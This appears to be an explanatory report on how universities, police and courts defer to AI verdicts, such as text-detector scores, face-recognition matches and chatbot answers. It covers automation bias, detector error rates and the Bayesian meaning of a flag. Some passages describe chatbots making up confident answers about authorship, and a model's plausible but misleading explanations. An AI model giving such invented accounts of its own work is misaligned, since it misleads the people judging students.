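# How institutions defer to AI judgments in disputes over authorship and fact

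## What it means to defer to an AI judgment

Universities, publishers, police forces and courts often have to decide who wrote a text, or what a person did, when the accused person denies the accusation. Some of the evidence now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a lecturer runs an essay through software that estimates how much of it a language model wrote, and a detective runs a security-camera image through a face-recognition program. An *AI verdict* is such a system's output on the disputed question. The *decision-maker* is the person or panel with authority to settle the dispute, such as a judge, an examiner, a journal editor or a university misconduct board. Decision-makers *defer* to an AI verdict when they adopt it in place of their own assessment, give it more weight than its reliability warrants, or give it weight without checking that it is reliable enough to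 justify that weight.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face-recognition program matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. Osorio sued the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio also alleges in his complaint that department policy allowed officers to use a match only as an investigative lead.

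### Three kinds of AI verdict

A *detector score* comes from an AI text detector, software that estimates whether a language model generated all or part of a text. Turnitin's detector, which appears in the plagiarism report that many universities already use, gives each prose sentence a value between 0 and 1 and labels every sentence above a threshold as AI. The lecturer sees the percentage of evaluated sentences with that label. A score of 62% therefore means that 62% of the evaluated sentences were labelled as AI, not that there is a 62% chance the student cheated. It need not mean 62% of the document either, since the software skips lists, headings, references and tables.

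A *match* links a trace to a person, for example by pairing a camera image with a licence photograph or a recorded voice with a known speaker. The program measures how closely the two resemble each other and returns either a yes or a ranked list of candidates. Even a correct match establishes only identity, not whether the man in the image knew that the check was bad. Wrong matches have put people in jail. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

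The last kind is a *chatbot's answer to a direct question*, as when someone pastes an essay into ChatGPT and asks whether ChatGPT wrote it. The reply is a plain statement about the past, often a confident one, so it looks more like a finding than a percentage does. But it has less evidence behind it, because the chatbot composes it like any other reply, without looking up what it wrote for other users. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may make up answers to such questions and that these answers are not reliable evidence of authorship.

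### One dispute, from output to appeal

Take an invented case. Jana, a second-year history student, submits an essay that she wrote herself, and the detector returns a score of 62%.

By the *output* stage, the vendor has set the threshold and the university has decided to scan every essay instead of only those that a lecturer had doubts about, though nobody has read anything yet. Deference can begin here if the university treats an unflagged essay as cleared. Turnitin displays no score below 20% because low scores are the most prone to false alarms, so a blank report does not show that a student wrote the essay.

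The *first reader* is Jana's lecturer, who opens the report and sees the score and the highlighted passages before reading the essay. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* asks educators to balance the score against what they know of the student and the student's work. Seeing the score first makes that harder. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) points out that public bodies usually show an official the machine's assessment first and then ask only whether to confirm or modify it. The official never has to form a separate view, and the machine's assessment can anchor their judgment. When Agudo and colleagues had volunteers judge mock criminal cases with wrong AI advice, accuracy suffered most among those who saw the advice before giving their own judgment.

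Reading the essay afterwards may not give the lecturer an independent check on the score. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from students in Vermont and 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. The students took neutral, unemotional prose as a sign of AI, while the editors took enthusiasm and a promotional tone as the sign. A lecturer who wants to confirm a 62% score could therefore probably find support for it in either kind of prose. If she also asks a chatbot for a second opinion and gets the same answer, her file holds two AI judgments and no evidence from any other source.

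In the *accusation*, the lecturer puts the score into words. "62% of evaluated sentences crossed a threshold" easily becomes "62% AI-generated" on a referral form, and the next reader never learns of the difference. This may be the first Jana hears of the score, because Turnitin shows it only to instructors and administrators unless an instructor shares a copy. Osorio's complaint describes a similar change, in which a lead came to be treated as an identification.

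At the hearing, Jana produces drafts and notes. The board can defer to the AI verdict by leaving them unopened. It can also defer by asking her to explain the score away, because that treats the verdict as correct unless she disproves it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions. Board members may defer for a similar reason, since they would have to answer for clearing a guilty student against the score but could point to the software if they had followed it.

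The *finding* is the board's written decision, and the reasons it gives are the best place to look for deference. One way to check is to remove every sentence that relies on the score and see whether the remaining sentences still make a case.

Jana can then *appeal*, but many appeal bodies ask only whether the board followed its procedure, so they can dismiss the appeal without anyone having tested the detector. They may also be impressed that a lecturer and a whole board reached the same view, although all of them relied on one output. Reliance on untested machine evidence can go on for years, as it did in the Post Office Horizon convictions, where British courts accepted faulty accounting software's record of missing money.

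### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying this kind of reliance in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models could write essays. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse meant neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how the people around it would then perform.

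Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied overreliance as *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and so to repeat its errors. They distinguished *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite contrary information or without checking for any, from *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it.

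Their best-known experiment, published in 1999, used 80 students and a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, gives the details. Each student flew eight trials, following a moving target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

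Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not flag, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, even though correct gauges were on the same screen. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. A board that describes itself as sceptical of detectors may therefore still follow them.

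These were students playing a game with little at stake, but professionals have made similar mistakes. In another simulation, described in Aviation Today, nearly every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 more students. Neither adding a second crew member nor telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives had a measurable effect on either kind of error. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of a possible six, but did not change errors of omission. The result for two-person crews is a problem for any institution that relies on panel size as a safeguard.

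The board commits an error of commission if it finds against Jana. If a lecturer passes another student's machine-written essay because the detector didn't flag it, the university commits an error of omission. Normally only the first kind of error leads to a dispute, because there is no accusation to contest when an essay isn't flagged. Records of disputes therefore omit a large part of detectors' mistakes.

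Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, a person fails to consult contrary evidence that is within reach. In the *strong* form, the person considers the evidence and follows the machine anyway. A board that never opens Jana's drafts shows the weak form, which more time or a stricter procedure might fix. A board that reads the drafts, finds them convincing and still goes with the score shows the strong form. It already has the evidence it needs, so those changes might not help.

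### Algorithm aversion

People can also defer too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the title phrase for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than human judgment. In their first experiment, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts next to the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the true results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

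The model outperformed human forecasters in all five studies. The humans produced 15–29% more error than the model when predicting students' success, and 90–97% more when ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less willing to bet on it. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model and the human perform, 610 saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human make mistakes, usually larger ones, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

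Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human, so the aversion came from seeing the model make errors, not from a general dislike of machines. In authorship disputes, a misconduct board seldom learns afterwards who wrote the essay, so its members rarely see the detector fail and have little reason to lose whatever trust they started with.

Later work does not support a general rule that people trust machines too little, or too much. In 2019 other researchers reported the opposite result, which they called "algorithm appreciation", after their participants favoured a machine's advice over a person's. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu and seven co-authors tried to reconcile the two results with a meta-analysis of 163 studies. They found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for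 individual treatment, and otherwise favour humans. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveyed experiments in economics and likewise found both underuse of good systems and over-reliance on deficient ones. Many boards probably see whether a machine wrote an essay as a technical question, the sort on which people lean towards AI, though the student is likely to see it as a question about her as an individual.

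### When agreement becomes a bias

Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a bias. In Skitka's simulator, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it, so the aid helped overall. But the aid itself was right on 88, so the students who used it were almost exactly as accurate as the machine they were supposed to be checking.

Reliance on an AI judgment is sound, rather than biased, if people agree with it less often when it is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 100 essays, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly, and two boards each review all the flags. The first board upholds the 90 correct flags and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second upholds 81 of the correct flags and 9 of the wrong ones. Both boards agree with the detector 90% of the time, but the second agrees equally often whether the detector is right or wrong. Its review is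 no better than cancelling 10 of the accusations at random.

A high rate of agreement with an AI system is weak evidence of deference on its own. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't show how often officials endorsed a wrong rating, because the first covers their dealings with the system in general and the second covers only high-risk ratings.

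Running the test properly requires someone who knows the right answer. Experimenters can arrange that by planting errors, as Skitka did and as later researchers did with experts, including Greek teachers in a grading experiment. A board hearing a live dispute can't do this, so it has to rely on how the system performed in cases where the answer was known, and on what else it knows about the case.

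### Error rates, base rate and standard of proof

The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases, such as human-written texts, that a system wrongly flags. Turnitin says it keeps this rate under 1% for documents that score above 20%. It also says that before each update it tests its detector on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT's release.

The *true positive rate* is the share of AI-written texts, or of guilty cases, that the system flags. A vendor can usually lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold for flagging, but the system then misses more of these texts or cases, a tradeoff Turnitin openly accepts.

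The *base rate* is the share of examined cases that have the feature being looked for. The fewer students in a course use AI to write their essays, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of the disuse of automation to designers who set alarms without considering how rare the danger was, so that operators heard mostly false alarms and began to ignore the alarms.

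The *standard of proof* is how probable an accusation must be before an institution may act on it. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts and many misconduct boards require only that the accusation be more likely true than not. An arrest requires less proof than a conviction, but the judge in Osorio's case held that an uncorroborated AI match is not enough even for an arrest.

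## How software decides who wrote a text, and how often it errs

An AI text detector works only from the finished text. It has no record of how Jana wrote her essay and no source document to compare it with. The software measures features of her wording, combines them into a score and flags the essay if the score reaches a threshold.

### From wording to score

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model works through the text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" a probability of one in four and "treaty" one in a million. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal across the text. If the model gives each token in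 the text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

Chatbots build their replies mostly from likely tokens, so their prose tends to have low perplexity. It also tends to have low *burstiness*, meaning its sentences vary little in length and structure. But people write predictable prose too, especially if they have a small vocabulary or follow a set format, and a detector that relies on perplexity alone can confuse their prose with a chatbot's. Some newer methods use more than one language model. Binoculars, for example, compares the probabilities that different models give to the same text.

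The most common way to detect AI-generated text is to train a classifier, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026). Developers collect texts by people and texts by AI, label them, and train a program to tell the two apart. The program can use perplexity figures, or it can work from the raw text and find its own patterns. The second method is usually a little more accurate, but it is harder to explain and can fail badly on kinds of text that were missing from the training data.

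Pangram, a company whose detector appears in most of the recent tests, trains its classifier on "mirrored" texts, AI-written counterparts to human ones, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on differences in subject matter. According to Pangram's account of its method, the company then runs the classifier over large collections of human writing, adds the wrongly flagged texts to the training set and retrains it. It also tunes the system so that a false positive is one-fifth as likely as a miss.

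Version 3.1 of Pangram's detector processes 1,024 tokens at a time, very roughly 750 English words, so it has to split longer essays into passages. The label on a sentence can then depend on the text around it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) describes trials with Pangram in which unchanged sentences moved into a different category when other parts of the text changed. The trials covered too few texts to give an error rate, but they are a reason to be careful about using highlighted sentences as evidence.

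A different technique, *watermarking*, needs the AI developer's cooperation. The developer makes the model favour certain tokens in a pattern that software can later detect. Finding the pattern is good evidence that a watermarked model produced the text, but its absence proves little because many models have no watermark.

### How the threshold turns a score into a flag

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases misses, by an amount that differs a lot between detectors.

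Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured this tradeoff in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They then ran the texts through three commercial detectors, which score each text from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of human passages that each detector flagged as AI-written at different thresholds, and the share it missed of the passages written by Claude Opus 4, one of the four models.

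| Detector | Threshold | Human passages flagged | Claude Opus 4 passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1 | 0.10% | 1.2% |
| Pangram | 0.5 | 0.00% | 2.2% |
| Pangram | 0.9 | 0.00% | 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 0.27% | 29.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.5 | 0.11% | 37.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.9 | 0.11% | 42.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.1 | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.5 | 0.71% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.9 | 0.71% | 3.0% |

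With a higher threshold, Originality.ai missed another 12% of the AI passages and wrongly flagged only a handful fewer human ones. GPTZero's scores were almost all close to 0 or 1, which is presumably why raising its threshold hardly changed its results and would have protected almost no students from being wrongly flagged.

A bad result can also come from a badly chosen threshold. When Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of Claude Opus 4's passages in every genre. This is a best case, because they chose the thresholds using the test passages, while a university would have to set its threshold before seeing the essays.

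"Artificial Writing and Automated Detection" suggests that institutions first cap the share of human-written texts a detector may wrongly flag as AI, say at 0.5%. They then find the threshold that keeps each detector under the cap on relevant texts, and compare how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector in the study that met a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text.

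A detector's false positive rate can be much higher on other texts than on the benchmark used to set its thresholds. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an openly available Pangram model, with thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts. On web pages from before the spread of chatbots, the model wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were causing the false positives. Student essays have reference lists, set headings and assignment wording that the texts in a vendor's benchmark may lack.

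### What "78% AI" means

The meaning of a result like "78% AI" depends on the product. In a Turnitin report, such as the one that gave Jana 62%, it is the share of sentences the software labeled as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) explains that GPTZero estimates the probability that a document is AI-written, mixed or human, then picks the most probable category. A GPTZero result of 78% could therefore be the estimated probability that the whole document is AI-written. Other systems estimate how much of the wording AI produced or how heavily it edited the text.

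A detector's score may not be a true probability, even if it looks like one. In the Chicago study, the Pangram threshold that best separated human from AI text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 0.9994 for résumés. A score of 0.78 would therefore have classified a review as AI text but a résumé as human text.

However the 78% is interpreted, it is not the probability that this student broke the rules, which also depends on the base rate and the other evidence. It also does not measure how much of the thinking was the student's own. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out another difference from plagiarism software in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. A plagiarism report cites a source that a lecturer can open and compare with the essay, while a detector's report contains nothing equivalent to check.

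### Asking a chatbot instead

A lecturer who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks "Did you write this?" is asking about something the chatbot normally has no record of. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, criticised an early experiment that relied on this question. ChatGPT identified 46 of 50 essays as AI-written, for a reported accuracy of 92%. But it had written all 50, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

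Whether a text reads like AI is a question of style, which a language model can at least attempt to judge. Hao's description of asking a chatbot as highly unreliable, with many errors in both directions, was fair for most of the period since 2022 but is no longer true of the best models, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) show in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave a range of models one document at a time and a long, structured prompt, with no web access. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the origin of the prose correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

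In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, though the result does little to promote Pangram, because it suggests that a general-purpose chatbot could replace its detector.

These results do not show that a casual question to a chatbot, which is what a busy lecturer is likely to try, would be as accurate. The study's prompt asked for a numbered list of observations with quotations before any verdict, and asking for these first improved accuracy. A casual question skips this step, and the lecturer may be using a free or outdated model. In the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged the prose in about 14% of fully human documents. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*,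 Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the small model GPT-5 Nano on academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and it flagged 46.7% of them. A dedicated detector at least has a fixed version, a threshold and a record of testing. An improvised question to a chatbot usually has none of these, so its error rate is unknown.

The chatbot's explanation is not an independent check either. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date in a text as proof that a human wrote it, because the date suggested the text was older than language models. When it used this argument on AI-written prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. A board that read only the explanation might well have found it persuasive.

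### Accuracy on ordinary human and AI text

Testing for false positives requires texts that are certainly human, so researchers mostly use writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The leading commercial detectors now make few errors on such texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them on 495 passages of blogging, fiction and scientific writing by 99 authors. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from newer AI models, and both detectors classified all 400 correctly.

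| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 | 0% | 0.71% | 0.11% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues, 2013–15 abstracts | 306 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0% | not tested | not tested |

If a detector makes no errors on *n* independent texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 200 texts, that upper limit is 1.5%, a rate that would affect many students at a large university. It falls to about 0.03% for 9,687 texts. Therefore, only the largest test supports a claim of near-zero false positives, and only for the kinds of text it included.

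Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero on writing closer to student work, the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2025. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays as AI-written. In the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme forbade AI use. Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence flags, so a university that acts on weaker flags should expect more errors.

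They also asked admissions officers to judge essays by eye. Given one essay that GPTZero had labeled AI-written and one it had labeled human-written, the officers would have rated the AI-labeled essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because this comparison treats GPTZero's labels as correct, it can't show how often people catch the software's mistakes. Still, it gives little reason to think that replacing detectors with instinct would make accusations more accurate.

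The best detectors also catch almost all text that a model wrote from a simple prompt and nobody changed. Each of the three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed at most 0.7% of it. Detectors miss more AI text when a person or software has rewritten it, or when the passage is short. In the Chicago study, GPTZero missed up to 13% of AI-written product reviews under 50 words, compared with at most 5% of the full set.

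Detectors can also miss text from new models until they are updated. Pangram (2026) told its customers in May that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human-written, and released an update to fix this. Reports of a detector's accuracy should therefore include the date and the detector's version number.

None of the tests in the table covers Turnitin, the detector that Jana's lecturer used. The available figures come mostly from companies. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites a Turnitin white paper that reports a false positive rate of 0.51% on academic writing, and gives 0.004% for Pangram's own product. Pangram, a competitor of Turnitin, chose that comparison, and the two companies used different texts. But if both figures are right, Turnitin wrongly flags more than 100 human essays for each one that Pangram wrongly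 flags.

### The spread between detectors

Free and experimental detectors vary much more. For *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim obtained 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, an editing service where one of them works. Each pair is an academic text by a non-native English writer and a professional editor's revision of it. To measure false positives, they ran 13 openly available detectors on the documents that predate ChatGPT.

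The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. All four detectors that used simple token statistics flagged practically everything. Among the rest, RADAR flagged 88% of the unedited documents, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and Binoculars almost none. A low rate alone doesn't show that a detector is good, since one that never flags anything also has a rate of zero. But an institution that picks a free detector without testing it could end up with one that flags every student's work.

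The human editing cut MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another detector's, LastDE+, from 19.9% to 27.3%. Both versions of each document had the same author and content, so these detectors were responding to how polished the text was as well as to who or what wrote it. The study included no commercial detectors and ran the public ones with their default settings. Its range of 0% to 100% therefore shows how badly a detector can fail, but can't be used as an estimate for Pangram or Turnitin.

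Even within one family of detectors, the error rate depends heavily on the text. In 2019 OpenAI used a language model called RoBERTa to build a detector for text from its model GPT-2. The RoBERTa detector in Park and colleagues' study flagged 93% of the unedited academic documents. A RoBERTa detector in the Chicago study flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on genre. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged under 2%. Differences in version and settings may explain part of this variation, but nobody could have predicted one of these figures from another.

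Chambers and Kelley tested whether detectors are more likely to flag autistic writers, as some autistic students and academics suspect. They compared posts from forums for autistic people with posts from similar general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. After they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference was statistically significant but small, about four or five extra flags per thousand posts. They inferred who was autistic from the forum, and some of the later posts may have been AI-written. More importantly, the detector dates from 2019 and targets a model that hardly anyone now uses to write essays. The study justifies testing current products for the same bias, but it does not show that they have it.

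### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known finding of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

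The detectors probably flagged the foreign students' TOEFL essays because they had low perplexity, meaning their wording was predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the TOEFL essays flagged by all seven detectors were markedly more predictable than the others. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate dropped to 11.6%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

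People still quote the 61% figure as if it described current products. Do (2026) uses it in *AI detectors and the fairness gap* to argue that detectors misread international students more than any other group, though he also mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments. Later evidence suggests the problem is much smaller in good commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants, or among those who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

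The direction of the bias may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by learners were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that flags predictable prose as AI-generated would then be more likely to wrongly flag native speakers than learners.

The 2023 study was right about the detectors it tested, and Park and colleagues' results show that some free detectors still flag non-native writing very often. Evidence from one American graduate programme is not enough to rule out bias in a commercial detector everywhere it is used. A university with many international students should ask for false positive rates measured on essays like the ones those students write.

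### Text origin and authorship

All of these accuracy figures depend on which texts count as AI. That is easy to decide if a student wrote every word or a chatbot produced the essay from a one-line prompt, but a lot of writing lies in between. Desai and colleagues therefore separate a text's *ideas* (what its author decided to say) from its *prose* (the words used to say it). Either can come from a person or an AI, which gives four combinations. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged who wrote the prose in every sampled document that a person had worded, but in only 81% of those where AI had written or polished a person's ideas.

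Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. The benchmarks counted a text as AI prose however lightly a model had edited it, and in one set the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues therefore didn't score Pangram on these texts.

Karr and colleagues tested two detectors on human text edited by AI, using published abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had refined. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They treat this as a risk to writers who use AI within the rules. But their prompt asked for improved, more human-sounding prose, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. These flags would be correct at a university that bans AI rewriting, but could lead to accusations against students who had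 done nothing wrong at one that allows it.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent abstracts in their original form, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. The flags may be false positives, or theologians may have used AI more. The study can't settle this because nobody knows how the abstracts were written.

AI text edited by a person is at least as hard to detect. Hao concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify these mixed texts.

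Suppose Jana had written her essay in Czech and put it through translation software. The argument would be entirely hers, but the software would have chosen nearly all of the English words. Las Vergnas notes that Pangram's documentation places AI translations outside the detector's scope. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their false positive count because they suspected that some of them involved machine translation. Detector scores for translated essays have therefore been little tested, and a university first needs a rule on whether students may translate their work this way.

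One proposed score is meant to measure the human contribution directly, by comparing how surprising a text is to a language model with and without the person's prompt. If the total surprisal is 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it, the score credits the person with 60% of the text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows that this score depends heavily on which prompt is on record. In one test, the same articles averaged 85% human when scored with the full prompt and 15% when scored with only part of it.

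A better language model would not solve the problem, because the transcript doesn't show whether the person composed a prompt or pasted it from another chatbot. Amin and colleagues prove that if a machine could have written the prompt, any method that uses only the transcript must in the worst case be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question. Establishing what the person contributed requires evidence of how the text was produced.

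*Who Wrote This?* distinguishes three related tasks: judging whether a text resembles human or machine writing, working out how it was made, and vouching that a named student wrote it under the rules of an assignment. Detectors judge resemblance, while a misconduct board usually needs to know whether the student wrote the essay under the rules.

AI models can sometimes identify who wrote a text, but that is unlikely to help Jana. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from the text alone. This works for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it and named none of the writers correctly. Most students are similarly unfamiliar to these models.

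Knowing for certain where the words came from would not establish who did the intellectual work. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers who submit identical text, worded by the same model. A perfect detector would give both the same score, even though the researchers worked differently. One had the model construct the argument and accepted it without criticism. The other developed and tested the argument over a long exchange, and asked the model only to write it up.

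## Calculating what a detector's flag proves

Even if a misconduct board only needs to know whether AI wrote a flagged essay, it can't work out how likely that is from the detector's error rates alone. The false positive rate covers only essays that students wrote themselves, and the board doesn't know whether this essay is one of them. The board also needs the base rate (here, the share of essays that AI wrote) and a rule for combining the numbers.

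### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays and students wrote the other 9,000. A detector that catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the student essays will flag 900 AI essays and 90 student essays. AI wrote 900 of the 990 flagged essays, so a flag is right about 91% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting essays, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The *prior odds* are the odds before anyone sees the evidence, here 1,000 AI essays to 9,000 human ones, or 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The detector flags 90% of AI essays and 1% of human ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 90. The rule is:

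posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 1/9 by 90 gives posterior odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

The board can then use these odds as the prior odds for the next piece of evidence. Suppose that, among students whose essays are flagged, honest ones are ten times as likely as cheating ones to have drafts like Jana's. The drafts then have a likelihood ratio of 1/10, and the odds of cheating fall from 10:1 to 1:1. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues warn in *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) that AI agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a revision history that looks like a person's. As more cheating students use such agents, the likelihood ratio of drafts gets closer to 1, the value at which drafts no longer change the odds.

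### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The table shows the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written, for a detector that catches 90% of AI essays.

| Base rate | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% | 8% |
| 2% | 95% | 65% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 30% | 99.7% | 97% | 79% |

If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the original detector flags 180 AI essays and 98 human ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. With the original 10% base rate but a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector wrongly flags only nine essays, and 99% of its flags are right.

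The last column matters even for a detector that performs well overall, because some people may write in a way that it often mistakes for AI. If it flags 10% of their honest essays, and 10% of the essays from this group are AI-written, a flag against one of them is as likely to be wrong as right. Suppose 5% of the honest essays come from this group. The detector wrongly flags 45 of their 450 honest essays. If it also wrongly flags 45 of the other 8,550, its overall false positive rate is still 1%. The vendor's advertised figure would be accurate, even though half of the false flags would fall on the group that wrote 5% of the honest essays.

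In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) argues that better software cannot remove this problem. Suppose 10% of students write so much like AI that any detector's flag rate for AI essays can be at most five percentage points higher than its flag rate for theirs. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then flag at least 75% of these students' honest work. Even if it flags no other students' honest work, its average false positive rate is at least 7.5%.

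The mathematics is right, but Garland chose the inputs as an illustration and nobody has measured them. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a detector's results how common writers that close to AI could be. In the largest test described earlier, Pangram caught 97% of AI texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones, which means at most about one in 3,000 of those human texts could have come from such writers. This limit applies only to the kinds of text in that test. Garland expects more overlap between human and AI writing in tightly constrained tasks, such as a 500-word summary of a set article.

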